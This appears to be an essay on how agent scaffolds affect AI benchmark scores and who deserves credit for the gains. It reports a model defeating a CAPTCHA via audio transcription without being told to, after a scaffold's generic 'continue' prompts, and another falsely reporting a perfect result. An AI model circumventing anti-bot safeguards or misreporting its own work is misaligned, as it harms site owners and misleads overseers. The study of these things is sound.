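Small errors compound over long tasks. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and a task needs *n* steps, the task succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. At 95% per step, a 20-step task succeeds 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time.

Now suppose the scaffold checks every step, catches 80% of the failures, and allows one retry, which again succeeds 95% of the time. The chance that a step ends well is

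0.95 + (0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.988

and the task succeeds 0.988²⁰ = 79% of the time. Put another way, the longest task with at least an even chance of success grows from 13 steps to 57. The model is no better at any single step than it was before.

SWE-agent's check is a linter, a program that finds errors in code without running it. If an edit would introduce certain errors, such as a missing bracket, the scaffold discards it, shows the model the error and prompts it to try again. Without this check, the model tends to make new edits on top of a broken one.

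The arithmetic assumes that steps are independent, that accuracy stays constant, and that a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt. The last assumption is probably the least safe. In SWE-agent, an attempted edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failed edit the chance dropped to 57.2%. If retries in the example worked only 57% of the time, the task would succeed about 58% of the time instead of 79%. If every retry repeated the original mistake, the check would not improve the success rate.

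Correlation between steps can also help. In an extreme case, an agent that did every step correctly on 95% of tasks and every step wrongly on the rest would average 95% per step and still complete 95% of its 20-step tasks. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested the independence assumption on chains of up to 20 small jobs involving simulated online services. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the jobs individually, which predicts about 35% for a chain of 20, but it passed 72.7%. Part of the difference came from the grading, which did not recheck every intermediate job. The rest probably came from correlation, since a model that could handle the early jobs in one service could usually handle the later ones too. The 36% is therefore a useful baseline, but a real agent may do much better, or worse if its errors cause more errors.

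An 80% catch rate is also ambitious when the model has to check its own work. In 72% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the record contained evidence of the mistake before the run ended, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Because these runs all failed, they provide little evidence of how often checks succeed. But Li and colleagues found a similar problem with openJiuwen, which asks the model to recheck every requirement before finishing. In one task, Kimi K3 had to reproduce a game console's video output exactly. It compared one frame of its output with a different frame of its own reference model, found no mismatch, and reported a perfect result. When openJiuwen asked it to recheck, it repeated the same comparison and again reported a perfect result, but the grader found 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440.

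Some scaffolds also restart a model that has stopped too soon. This can be useful, but the scaffold may not detect why the model stopped. In another of Li and colleagues' tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran into a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep bots off a website. In three scaffolds it stopped and asked the user to complete the test. PI and DeepSeek Harness, a scaffold from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, ended the run there. openJiuwen automatically sent a generic message, twice, telling the model to continue working on the task. These messages led the model to install a speech recogniser, transcribe the audio version of the CAPTCHA and get in, though nobody had told it to defeat the test. openJiuwen's run earned full marks and the other two earned nothing, although many website owners would prefer the other two.

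### Several attempts and one answer

A model's replies vary, so it may fail a task once and solve it on another try. If it solves a task 20% of the time, five independent attempts will include at least one success 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). Repeated attempts reduce the risk that one unlucky choice early in a reply can spoil everything after it.

The operator needs one answer but has five, and picking one at random brings the success rate back to 20%. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) splits success into coverage, the chance that a correct answer appears, and selection, the chance that the agent then submits it. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that generating more candidates does not identify the right one, which takes another source of information, such as tests, a proof checker or a well-informed reviewer. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026),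 for example, eight attempts by a trained coding agent included a correct repair for 60.7% of the bugs, but the agent submitted a correct one for only 50.5%.

Imperfect tests limit the gain further. Suppose the tests pass every correct answer and one wrong answer in ten, and the scaffold submits the first answer that passes. Five attempts then produce a correct submission 58% of the time instead of 67%. Even unlimited attempts would raise this only to about 71%, because a wrong answer sometimes passes before a correct one. Voting doesn't remove the problem, since the most popular answer can be wrong. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites evidence that majority votes level off well below coverage.

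Correlation hurts repeated attempts more than it hurts a chain of steps. If "20%" means that the model always solves one task in five and never solves the others, five attempts are no better than one. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that the textbook formula is an upper limit whenever attempts are correlated in this way. *CUA-SWE* (2026) shows the effect on 29 tasks that involved building games. GPT-6 Astra solved 11 on the first attempt. At that rate, three independent attempts would solve about 76% of the tasks at least once, but the actual figure was 62%, and the third attempt added only one task. Consistent models gain the least from retries. In *CWE-bench* (2026), a test of repairing security flaws, GPT-6 Astra passed all four attempts on 138 of 250 tasks and had mixed results on just 44, so a retry could make the difference on few tasks.

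QED-Nano, a small model for writing mathematical proofs, comes with an open example of the technique. Its scaffold generates a pool of proofs, then repeatedly picks a few at random and has the model merge them into a new one. At the end, the model compares the surviving proofs in pairs until one is left. This is fairly safe for proofs, because a bad one can be discarded. But an agent that tries five times to pay an invoice may pay it five times. As Wan and colleagues point out, an agent cannot retry without consequences when it is connected to systems where its actions have side effects.

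### Larger token budgets

Every technique so far uses extra tokens. A scaffold can also let a model do more work than fits in a single reply, by calling it hundreds of times. OpenHands allows 500 steps by default. The shop's scaffold described at the start, whose calls grew by 500 tokens a round, would send about 2.6 million input tokens over 100 calls. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) reports that QED-Nano's scaffold raised the model's score on a set of Olympiad proofs from 40% to 57%, using about 22 times as many tokens as a single attempt.

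More tokens help only while the agent has something useful to do with them. SWE-agent's successful runs took a median of 12 steps, while its failures averaged 21, and Yang and colleagues doubted that a bigger budget would have made many of the failed runs succeed. The operator usually sets the budget, so two people with the same model and scaffold can end up with agents of different ability.

### Four loops compared

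METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, has described four scaffolds that combine these techniques in different ways. It normally tests models in two of them, ReAct and Triframe. The other two, Codex and Claude Code, are coding scaffolds made by OpenAI and Anthropic, included for comparison.

| Scaffold | How it reaches the next action | What else it adds |
|---|---|---|
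| ReAct | The model picks an action, sees the result and picks again | Almost nothing |
| Triframe | An advisor suggests a strategy, several actors propose actions, and several raters compare them; only the top-rated action runs | Selection before every action |
| Codex | A simple loop like ReAct's | A better file editor, long instructions and to-do lists |
| Claude Code | A simple main loop, which can start sub-agents to search code or plan | Long instructions and to-do lists |

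Triframe proposes several versions of each action before carrying one out, so it avoids paying the invoice five times. With one advisor, three actors and three raters, it would make seven model calls for every one that ReAct makes. Codex and Claude Code leave more of the work to the model, which can write a plan or start a sub-agent when the task seems to need one. In METR's tests, Claude Code did not clearly beat ReAct, and Codex did not clearly beat Triframe.

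### Whether a model can learn to do without its scaffold

It is slightly puzzling that such simple loops help strong models at all, because one might expect a model that can write a search program to carry out the search itself. Gai and colleagues trained models on the records of scaffolded runs to see whether they could learn to get the same results without the scaffold.

They began with very small models and two kinds of puzzle. The first used Dyck languages, strings of brackets in which every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket in the right order. The strings had 64 brackets of four types. The second was Sokoban, in which a player pushes a box onto a target, here on a five-by-five grid with up to three walls. Each puzzle also had an unfamiliar version, with different proportions of bracket types in the first and longer solutions in the second.

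One scaffold, used on both puzzles, backtracks. The model proposes a move, and a checker estimates, before and after the move, the model's chance of finishing correctly. If a move cuts that chance from 60% to 15%, the scaffold undoes it 75% of the time. The other scaffold, used only on Sokoban, keeps a list of positions still to explore and always continues from the most promising one. The model only suggests the two best moves from each position. With this scaffold, the small model solved 99% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles and 98% of unfamiliar ones.

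The researchers then trained a "student" of the same size on the complete records, including every mistake and backtrack. Students trained only on these records did worse than the original model without a scaffold, while those that started from the original model performed about as well as it did. Training on twenty times as many records, or for longer, barely changed the result.

Three things narrowed the gap:

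- **A larger student.** The biggest students overtook the backtracking scaffold on both puzzles. None quite caught up with the scaffold that explored a list of positions.
- **A simpler scaffold.** One version just deleted the last four brackets whenever a checker found a mistake. On ordinary strings, a same-size student reached about 97%, against 99.6% for the original model with a perfect checker. On unfamiliar strings it managed only 68%, against 87%.
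- **More written reasoning.** On arithmetic problems with 20 operations, a model trained to write out only the first few steps needed a scaffold to do well. When it learned to write out 19 or 20 steps, it did just as well without one.

The paper also proves that, for some problems, no amount of training would let a model match the scaffold on its own. One such problem is finding whether a route exists between two places in a network of, say, 1,000 places joined by one-way roads. A scaffold can solve this with a model that can only look up whether a particular road exists. It starts at the first place, notes everywhere it can reach, and repeats from each of those places, using at most a million look-ups and a few thousand bits of notes. A student model without the scaffold has to get from the map to the answer itself. A transformer, the design behind most language models, has a fixed number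 of layers, and each layer does its work largely in parallel. Gai and colleagues show that such a model cannot solve every case of the route problem as networks grow, even if it can write out some reasoning, as long as the number of words grows only with the logarithm of the map's size. So few words allow so few possible chains of reasoning that a shallow circuit could check them all at once. The proof depends on a standard conjecture in complexity theory that such circuits cannot solve every problem in a class called NL, which includes the route problem.

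The theorem does not apply to a model that can reason at length, as the leading hosted models now do. The experiments are also tiny by comparison, although the same pattern appeared with a more realistic model. Qwen3-1.7B, an open-weight model, solved 43.6% of a set of competition maths problems when a scaffold called it 85 times to generate separate solutions and merge them in stages. A student model of the same size levelled off at about 36%, and moving to a 4-billion-parameter model closed the gap.

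Both the model and the scaffold contributed to the agent's abilities here. The model made every individual judgement, but the scaffold organised them into a search that the model could not carry out alone. Even an honest test of the bare model could therefore miss an ability that appears when the model runs inside a fairly simple program. A larger model, or one that reasons for longer, may do the same search by itself, and the scaffold's maintainer would then have added much less.

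### How a scaffold makes things worse

The same features can also lower performance. The SWE-agent paper tested a search tool that showed results one at a time, as many programs for people do. The model went through every result, which used up its budget, and it did worse than it had with no special search tool. METR noticed that Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code could follow its to-do list too rigidly. In one run, it found at the last of four steps that its solution was poor but submitted it anyway.

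Safeguards can also backfire. OpenHands stops an agent that repeats the same failing action, which ordinarily saves money. In Li and colleagues' tests, this safeguard ended 55 runs, only one of which scored above zero. It ended 48 of them because Kimi K3 kept sending an edit command without the text to insert. Kimi rarely did this in openJiuwen, which has separate commands for writing and editing files.

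Sometimes the scaffold itself produces the failure. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator, and the scaffold then issued a final answer that none of its agents had written. Anyone who saw only that answer would have blamed the model.

A scaffold that suits one model may be wrong for another. PI's lack of a time limit did little harm to GPT-6 Astra, which set its own limit on more than half of its commands and got its best results on two of three benchmarks in PI. Kimi K3 did best in openJiuwen on all three. An operator who switches models can therefore get a noticeably better or worse agent, even if the maintainer hasn't changed the code.

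## How much scaffolds add

In tests that change only the scaffold, a well-made one adds roughly 10 percentage points to a good model's score on coding tasks. Published claims range from zero to 80 points, partly because people compare different things.

Suppose a model solves 10 of 100 tasks without a scaffold, 40 in a minimal loop, and 50 in the best third-party scaffold. The developer has published a score of 47 using its own scaffold. Someone could truthfully report that scaffolds add 40, 30, 10, or 3 points to this model, depending on which two scores they compare.

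The differences matter for responsibility. A minimal loop is so easy to write that any developer should expect the first 30 points. The next 10 are the work of whoever designed the better scaffold. Outsiders have pushed the model 3 points beyond its developer's own result.

### Bare model against minimal loop

Researchers seldom compare a model's performance with and without a scaffold, because a bare model cannot attempt most agent tasks, and a score of zero would be little help in judging how much the scaffold's loop adds.

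In the SWE-agent paper, Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on 300 real bugs. As a baseline, a search program put the files most likely to be relevant into the prompt and the model wrote a fix in a single reply, which solved 2.7% of the bugs. The same model solved 11% when it worked in a loop with an ordinary command line, and 18% when it used SWE-agent's own commands in the loop. The loop added about 8 percentage points and the better commands added 7, although the loop's gain was a fourfold increase on a very low score.

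That result is for one model from 2024. QED-Nano's gain on Olympiad proofs doesn't show how much a minimal loop adds, because its scaffold did far more than run the model in a loop.

### Minimal loop against the best scaffold

METR ran an early test of scaffolds in March 2024, using 195 fairly easy tasks that ranged from repairing a server to estimating quantities. The basic scaffold let the model run commands and Python code. Later versions added a file editor, a web browser and better prompts. In the most elaborate version, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and the scaffold carried out the one rated highest by a second model trained on 8,947 human ratings. GPT-4 solved about 30% of the tasks with the basic scaffold and 38% with the most elaborate one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

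OpenAI's own work on the model had made a much bigger difference. METR ran the raw version of GPT-4, before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, in the same basic loop, and it solved only about 5%. The further training added about 26 points, roughly the same gain as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. That figure is probably a little high, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, but most of this agent's ability still came from the developer. METR tentatively concluded that dramatic gains are hard to get once a developer has competently trained a model for this kind of work, though it expected plenty of room for improvement.

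The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported a larger gain in December 2025. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares SWE-bench results over time for the strongest model in a simple ReAct loop and the strongest model in the best outside scaffold available at the time. The gap was widest in late 2024, when scaffolding raised the average success rate by "almost 40%". AISI does not specify whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. This is a serious omission because, from a starting rate of 40%, a 40% relative increase would give 56%, while a 40-point increase would give 80%.

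AISI also found that, historically, a new model in a simple loop did not match the best agent built on the previous generation of models. For a time, then, an operator could do better with an older model and a good scaffold than with a new model and a basic scaffold. The gap had narrowed in AISI's most recent tests.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a more tightly controlled comparison in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. They tested three models in three scaffolds on 100 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of SWE-bench, and ran every combination twice with a limit of 50 steps. The minimal scaffold never shortened the history and had no retries or checks. The improved one shortened the history, simplified the tool descriptions and retried failed tool calls. The full one also checked every step, watched for repeated actions, and could return to any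 of its last ten saved states.

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Total gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% | 8.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% | 8.5 |

Changing the model within any one scaffold moved the score by 5 points at most. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the variance due to scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance due to models. But they picked these three models because they had nearly the same scores on a public coding leaderboard, so the choice of model was bound to matter little. They say the ratio is not universal.

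The gains of 8.5 to 13 points are more useful. Most of Kimi's gain came from the shorter history and the retries, while most of GLM's came from the checks. A different model came first in each scaffold, but by no more than 2.5 points, which is too small a lead to trust from two runs of 100 tasks.

Zhang and colleagues also collected results from other groups. SWE-bench Pro is a harder set of software tasks, and Terminal-Bench is a set of command-line tasks.

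| Model | Test | Lower score | Higher score | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 45.9% in SEAL, a standard scaffold | 55.4% in Claude Code | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Terminal-Bench 2 | 69.7% before an automated redesign of the scaffold | 77.0% after it | 7.3 |
| Grok 4 | SWE-bench Verified | 58.6% in SWE-agent | 72–75% in xAI's own scaffold | 13–16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified Mini | 34% in HAL Generalist | 68% in SWE-agent | 34 |
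| GPT-5 | SWE-bench Verified Mini | 12% in HAL Generalist | 46% in SWE-agent | 34 |

The two largest gaps come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project that runs agents on nine benchmarks. For o4-mini, the gap between SWE-agent and the Generalist was nearly 48 points. SWE-agent was designed for fixing bugs, while the Generalist is meant for many kinds of task, so these figures mostly show how badly a general scaffold can suit a specialised job, rather than how much a good scaffold adds to a minimal loop.

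The research group Epoch AI found smaller differences between scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Those are the widest gaps, so a typical change of scaffold would matter less.

Scaffolds may add more on open-ended work, where no test shows that the model has finished. In June 2026, researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write instructions for a smaller model that composed poems. A hidden judge scored the poems, and Opus had to infer the judge's preferences from a limited number of scores. When the limit was high, Opus usually stopped long before reaching it.

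A new prompt and a scaffold together roughly doubled the model's final results. The prompt said that near-perfect scores were possible and suggested ways to search. Whenever the model submitted an answer, the scaffold started a fresh copy with a summary and the saved files. Cruder methods did worse. When the scaffold only told the model to work harder, the model declared in 13 of 15 runs that it had run out of improvements, though on average more than half the score in those runs was still left to gain.

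Part of the doubling came from a hint in the prompt that a nearly perfect answer existed, which a real operator would rarely know. GPT-5.5's result tripled when the researchers added only that hint and left its scaffold unchanged.

### The ARC-AGI-3 gap

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games from ARC Prize, a nonprofit foundation. The player gets no rules and no stated goal, and has to discover both by making moves. Scores depend on how many moves a model needs compared with people.

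ARC Prize's standard setup is close to a minimal loop. The model can write notes to carry forward, but the scaffold discards the model's private reasoning after every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out each game afresh at every turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest moves.

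OpenAI turned on two settings in its API, one that keeps the model's reasoning and one that summarises long histories. The score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI stood to benefit from a higher score, but its customers can turn on the same settings.

ARC Prize responded that its official scores leave out such provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Leaving them out makes sense for ranking models, but it is a bad way to find out what a customer's agent can do. ARC Prize has since begun to publish scores both with and without these settings.

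ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with an adapted one that uses OpenAI's memory features. The gap also depended on how much reasoning the tester allowed. It was 36 points at the highest setting (62.7% versus 98.6%) and more than 80 points at the low setting (17.5% versus 98.0%).

Extra spending does not explain this. The best run with the adapted setup cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best standard run, and the adapted setup used 49% fewer tokens on the games that both setups solved.

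GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November 2026. ARC Prize's *Results* lists it at 100%, while *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports 70.3% on the standard setup. Faisal reports a wider gap for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without one.

The Next Web's headline about the earlier model, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's contribution. On the standard setup, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. GPT-6 Astra therefore gained 55 points over GPT-5.6 Sol before the adapted setup added another 37.

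It is also debatable whether those 37 points should be attributed to the scaffold when assigning responsibility. The adapter mostly stopped discarding the model's own reasoning, using features OpenAI had built and trained its models to work with. It added no clever search method or outside knowledge. A volunteer who turned on the same settings would have a far more capable agent, but most of the credit or blame would belong to OpenAI.

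### The developer's published score against the best outside result

This comparison is the most directly relevant to whether a developer underestimated its own model, but it has the least evidence. The few available cases support different conclusions.

Sometimes the developer's score is higher than an outsider's. Grok 4 did better in xAI's own scaffold than in SWE-agent, so an outsider using SWE-agent would have added nothing to what xAI already knew. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the adapted score, 99.9%, which leaves outsiders almost no room for improvement on that test. Developers can be expected to report high scores when they use them to sell models. Their incentives are different on tests for dangerous abilities, where a high score can oblige them to add safeguards.

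Outsiders have also reported scores far above a developer's own. In July 2026, when OpenAI published its 38.3% score for GPT-5.6 Sol, three outside projects reported 99% or more on the same public games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. One of them, by Sergey Rodionov, cost $400 to run. Its agent writes a Python program that imitates the game, checks the program against the moves and results so far, and uses it to plan moves.

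The apparent gap of more than 60 points is not a reliable measure of the elicitation gap for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most leaderboard entries do not name the model, and the ARC-AGI-3 scores are self-reported. The outside agents could also run code, while the official scaffold that OpenAI adapted had no tools. The entries do show that a cheap scaffold can do extremely well on games its maintainer has been able to study.

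Earlier results are more trustworthy because ARC Prize ran the tests itself on unpublished puzzles. In June 2024, Ryan Greenblatt scored 43% on the original ARC test with a scaffold that had a model write and refine thousands of candidate programs for each puzzle, for a total of $40,000. Six months later, Jeremy Berman reached 53.6% for $2,900 by "evolving" programs, keeping the better ones and varying them. Berman used a similar method on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor, and scored 29.4% in September 2025. The leaderboard does not give the same models' scores in a minimal loop, so even these verified results do not show how much the scaffolds added.

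ARC Prize also adapted OpenClaw to play ARC-AGI-3, with memory and the ability to run code. In May 2026 it scored 5.2% on the public games and cost $2,912 to run. *Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) notes that the best model on the official leaderboard had reached only 1.5% by the end of June. The two scores come from different sets of games, but if OpenClaw helped at all, it helped by a few points. An operator who installs a popular general-purpose scaffold may get very little of the gain a specialist can achieve.

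### Faults in the comparisons

Elaborate scaffolds usually use more tokens. Zhang and colleagues limited the number of steps but not the number of tokens, and a scaffold that checks every step is likely to use more tokens per step. In the poem experiment, the scaffolds that reset or shortened the history used about 2.4 times as many tokens as the same prompt without them. A fairer baseline would let the minimal loop use as many tokens as the elaborate scaffold, perhaps on several attempts.

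METR handled this better by allowing every agent 500,000 tokens per task. Scores had levelled off before that limit, so a bigger budget would probably not have helped the basic loop much.

Equal budgets are right for judging how much credit a scaffold's designer deserves, but less appropriate for judging what someone could do with a model, since an operator with enough money can buy more tokens. That agent's score depended partly on Greenblatt's $40,000, and a developer that tested only $100 worth of attempts would not have seen that result.

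Baselines are another problem, because nobody has agreed what a minimal loop contains. METR tested a version of ReAct and an August 2023 release of Auto-GPT with the same model as its own basic loop, which had two tools and a short prompt. Both outside scaffolds did noticeably worse, so the basic loop would have seemed to add a lot if either had been the baseline. The minimal scaffold in Zhang and colleagues' test had wordy tool descriptions and no way to recover from errors. A more carefully written simple loop might have scored higher and reduced the full scaffold's measured gain.

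A designer who has seen the tasks can also build knowledge of them into the scaffold. In April 2026, ARC Prize put as much human intelligence as it could into a scaffold it called the Human Intelligence Harness. The agent scored 95.3% on the public games, but that score doesn't measure the model's own ability. Scores on public games can be misleading even without special tuning. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on them in the standard setup and 7.8% on the official leaderboard.

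According to ARC Prize (2026), the maker of one prize-winning entry in the 2026 competition found that results on the public games did not reliably predict results on the leaderboard. That entry did best with all its extra components switched off. METR avoided the problem by not using its test tasks when developing its scaffolds.

People also tend to publish their best results, which can exaggerate how much scaffolds add. Suppose 20 scaffolds are equally good, and each has an even chance of solving each of 100 tasks. Their scores will average 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, but the best of the 20 will typically score about 59%. Reporting only that score would make it look like a 9-point improvement. The effect is usually smaller on real tasks, which are less random than coin tosses, but it still applies to AISI's line of best agents and to Epoch AI's widest gaps.

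Some failures do get published. ARC Prize lists a scaffold with six cooperating agents that scored 38.1% for $18,000, alongside Rodionov's 99% for $400. Zhang and colleagues mention that the software company Vercel raised an agent's success rate from 80% to 100% by cutting its tools from 15 to 2.

Most of these faults make scaffolds look better than they are, but studies can also underestimate them. A minimal loop that already scores 95% leaves only 5 points to gain, and studies can only test scaffolds that already exist. METR's tasks were also unlike the dangerous ones that safety tests are meant to detect, and METR warned that developers may have left more room for improvement on those.

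For ordinary coding tasks, I would not expect a better study to overturn the estimate of roughly 10 points over a decent loop.

 Estimates for other kinds of work are much less secure, because they depend on a single test or on baselines with an obvious handicap.

### What would settle the size of the gain

Zhang and colleagues propose testing at least two models, each in at least two scaffolds, with the same tasks, API settings and stopping rules throughout. This would show whether one scaffold beats another, and whether it does so for more than one model. They also want every published score to come with a "Harness Card" listing the scaffold's tools, budgets, memory, checks and permissions.

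To settle the argument about responsibility, testers would need to run each model in a well-made minimal loop, in the scaffold from the developer's own tests, and in several outside scaffolds named in advance. They would also need to run the bare model wherever it could attempt the task. The tasks would have to be new to everyone who built the scaffolds, and the testers would have to repeat the runs at several token budgets and publish every result, including the failures.

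They would also need far more tasks than most of these studies used. For two success rates *p₁* and *p₂*, a standard approximation for the number of tasks per agent is

*n* = 7.84 × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, METR's comparison of 30% against 38% would need about 550 tasks per agent, and METR had 195. The 3-point gap in the example at the start, 47% against 50%, would need about 4,300. Giving every agent the same tasks reduces these numbers, sometimes by a lot, because differences in task difficulty then largely cancel out.

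A government institute or a large developer could afford such a study, but most volunteer maintainers could not. Outsiders would also need the developer's cooperation, since they cannot reproduce its test without knowing which scaffold, settings and budget it used. Testers would have to repeat at least part of the work after each model's release, once third parties have had time to build scaffolds around it.

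## Whether the gain shrinks as models improve

If scaffolds help each new model less, the developer's own test will come closer to showing what the model can do with any scaffold, and outsiders will have little to add. If the gain persists, outsiders will still be able to get more from each new model than the developer's test showed. On bug-fixing tests, the choice of scaffold now changes most strong models' scores by only a few points. On harder and more open-ended work, the gain shows no clear decline, though few studies have tracked it across several generations of models.

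### Bug fixing

*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a sharp decline in the gain from scaffolding on the public leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified. The baseline was mini-SWE-agent, a minimal loop whose only tool is the command line. With this loop, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 52.8% of the bugs, and with OpenHands it solved 13.6 percentage points more. Its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet, solved 64.9% with the loop, and OpenHands' lead fell to 5.5 points. Between the same two models, SWE-agent's lead over the loop fell from 9.6 points to 4.1.

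Leaderboard entries come from different teams with different settings, and two models are too few to judge a trend reliably. Hu and colleagues therefore ran ten open-weight models on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, using both mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. Across five Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, OpenCode's lead shrank from 6 percentage points to 2.7, a change of ten tasks that could be due to chance. The five DeepSeek models showed no steady trend. OpenCode barely helped the oldest, helped some of the middle ones more, and made almost no difference to the newest (34.3% against 33.7%). The researchers suspect that weak models cannot use a complicated scaffold and strong ones can manage without it.

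*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) is the most careful recent comparison. It tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and repeated many of the runs unchanged to measure how much the results varied by chance. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold typically altered 13% of outcomes, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold, while changing the model altered 26%.

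Four of the models also attempted the remaining 445 tasks, where Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model, did about 2 points better in Claude Code than in either of the other scaffolds. Liu and Han also handicapped Claude Code by removing its file-editing tools, removing its shell, or using a year-old release. On the 45 hard tasks, Claude Opus 5 came within one task of its normal result with each version. The earlier estimate of a gain of roughly 10 points over a decent loop is probably too high for the newest models on this kind of work.

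*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 repaired tasks. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the task 32%. Most of the rest was variation from run to run.

The 0.3% is less decisive than it sounds. Suppose one scaffold solves 45% of tasks and another 55%. Each is 5 points from the average, so the choice of scaffold contributes 0.05² = 0.0025 to the variance. The total variance of a pass-or-fail result with a 50% average success rate is 0.25, so a 10-point difference explains only 1% of it.

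GLM-5.3's score varied by 0.9 points between its best and worst scaffolds, Kimi K3's by 1.7, and that of Inkling, the weakest of the three, by 7.5. This fits the idea that stronger models depend less on their scaffolds, as well as the AI Security Institute's finding that simple loops have been catching up with the best outside agents.

There is a little evidence from outside coding too. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) compared a scaffold built for accounting with a plain loop on eight models. Only one model, Grok-4.5, had a gain that remained significant after statistical correction. It scored 7.5 points higher with the accounting scaffold.

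### The argument over METR's figures

In 2025, people who work on AI safety argued online about whether METR underestimates models by testing them in its own scaffolds. Critics pointed out that the makers of the commercial coding tools Claude Code and Cursor can put far more work into scaffolding than a nonprofit can. They argued that METR's results may give false reassurance if its scaffolds are worse than these, and that METR is publicly helping to make AI more capable if its scaffolds are as good. They also thought that developers move on to the next model before learning what the last one can do. They predicted that in three years people would know how to get much more out of the models of 2025, even if nobody could yet say how.

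Their opponents replied that a product can be very useful to programmers without raising a model's score on tasks like METR's. They noted that Claude Opus 4 had scored about 67% on SWE-bench Verified with only a command line and about 74% in a better scaffold, and that in METR's earlier test, better scaffolds had added far less than OpenAI's further training. In their view, waiting six months for a better-trained model would do more than years of work on scaffolds.

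METR tested the critics' claim in February 2026. It measures a model's time horizon, which is roughly how long humans need for the tasks that an agent completes half the time. It had already tested Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so it ran the same models in their developers' own products, Claude Code and Codex. It compared the horizons with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples from the results and recalculates the horizon for each one. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so the two were nearly tied. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so if anything it did worse.

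The products may have needed more tokens than METR's own scaffolds, so METR raised Claude Code's budget from 8 million tokens per task to 32 million, but the result barely changed. METR also checked failed runs by hand and restored credit where the scoring program had rejected correct answers over stray spaces or line breaks.

The opponents were right about these two models on these tasks. The test was a little unfair to the products because their makers designed them for use with a person present. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, sometimes ended a run by offering to do more work, though no user was there to reply. METR also suspected that a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might do better in it, but doubted that the time horizon would more than double.

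But the result is weak evidence that the gain is *shrinking*. METR had seen no major improvement from Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 in 2025, so the advantage on its tasks may have been small all along.

Some who disagreed with the critics conceded that models may have much more untapped ability on messy work, such as running a simulated vending business, where automatic tests can't measure how good the result is. Developers have put far more training and scaffolding effort into coding, which earns them a lot of money.

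### Starace's rejected prediction

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) directly tested whether the gain shrinks as models improve. Starace pre-registered the study, recording its predictions and methods before collecting data. One prediction was that the strongest models would be less sensitive to the choice of scaffold.

GAIA is a set of general-assistant questions that can require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace tested five models in three scaffolds on 53 easier GAIA questions and 86 harder ones, with three attempts at each question. The first scaffold, ReAct, was the baseline. The second divided the work among a planner, an actor that used the tools, and a rater that reviewed progress. The third had the model write a complete plan without tools and then carry it out from a fresh prompt.

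The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points, leaving out attempts that a software defect spoiled.

| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

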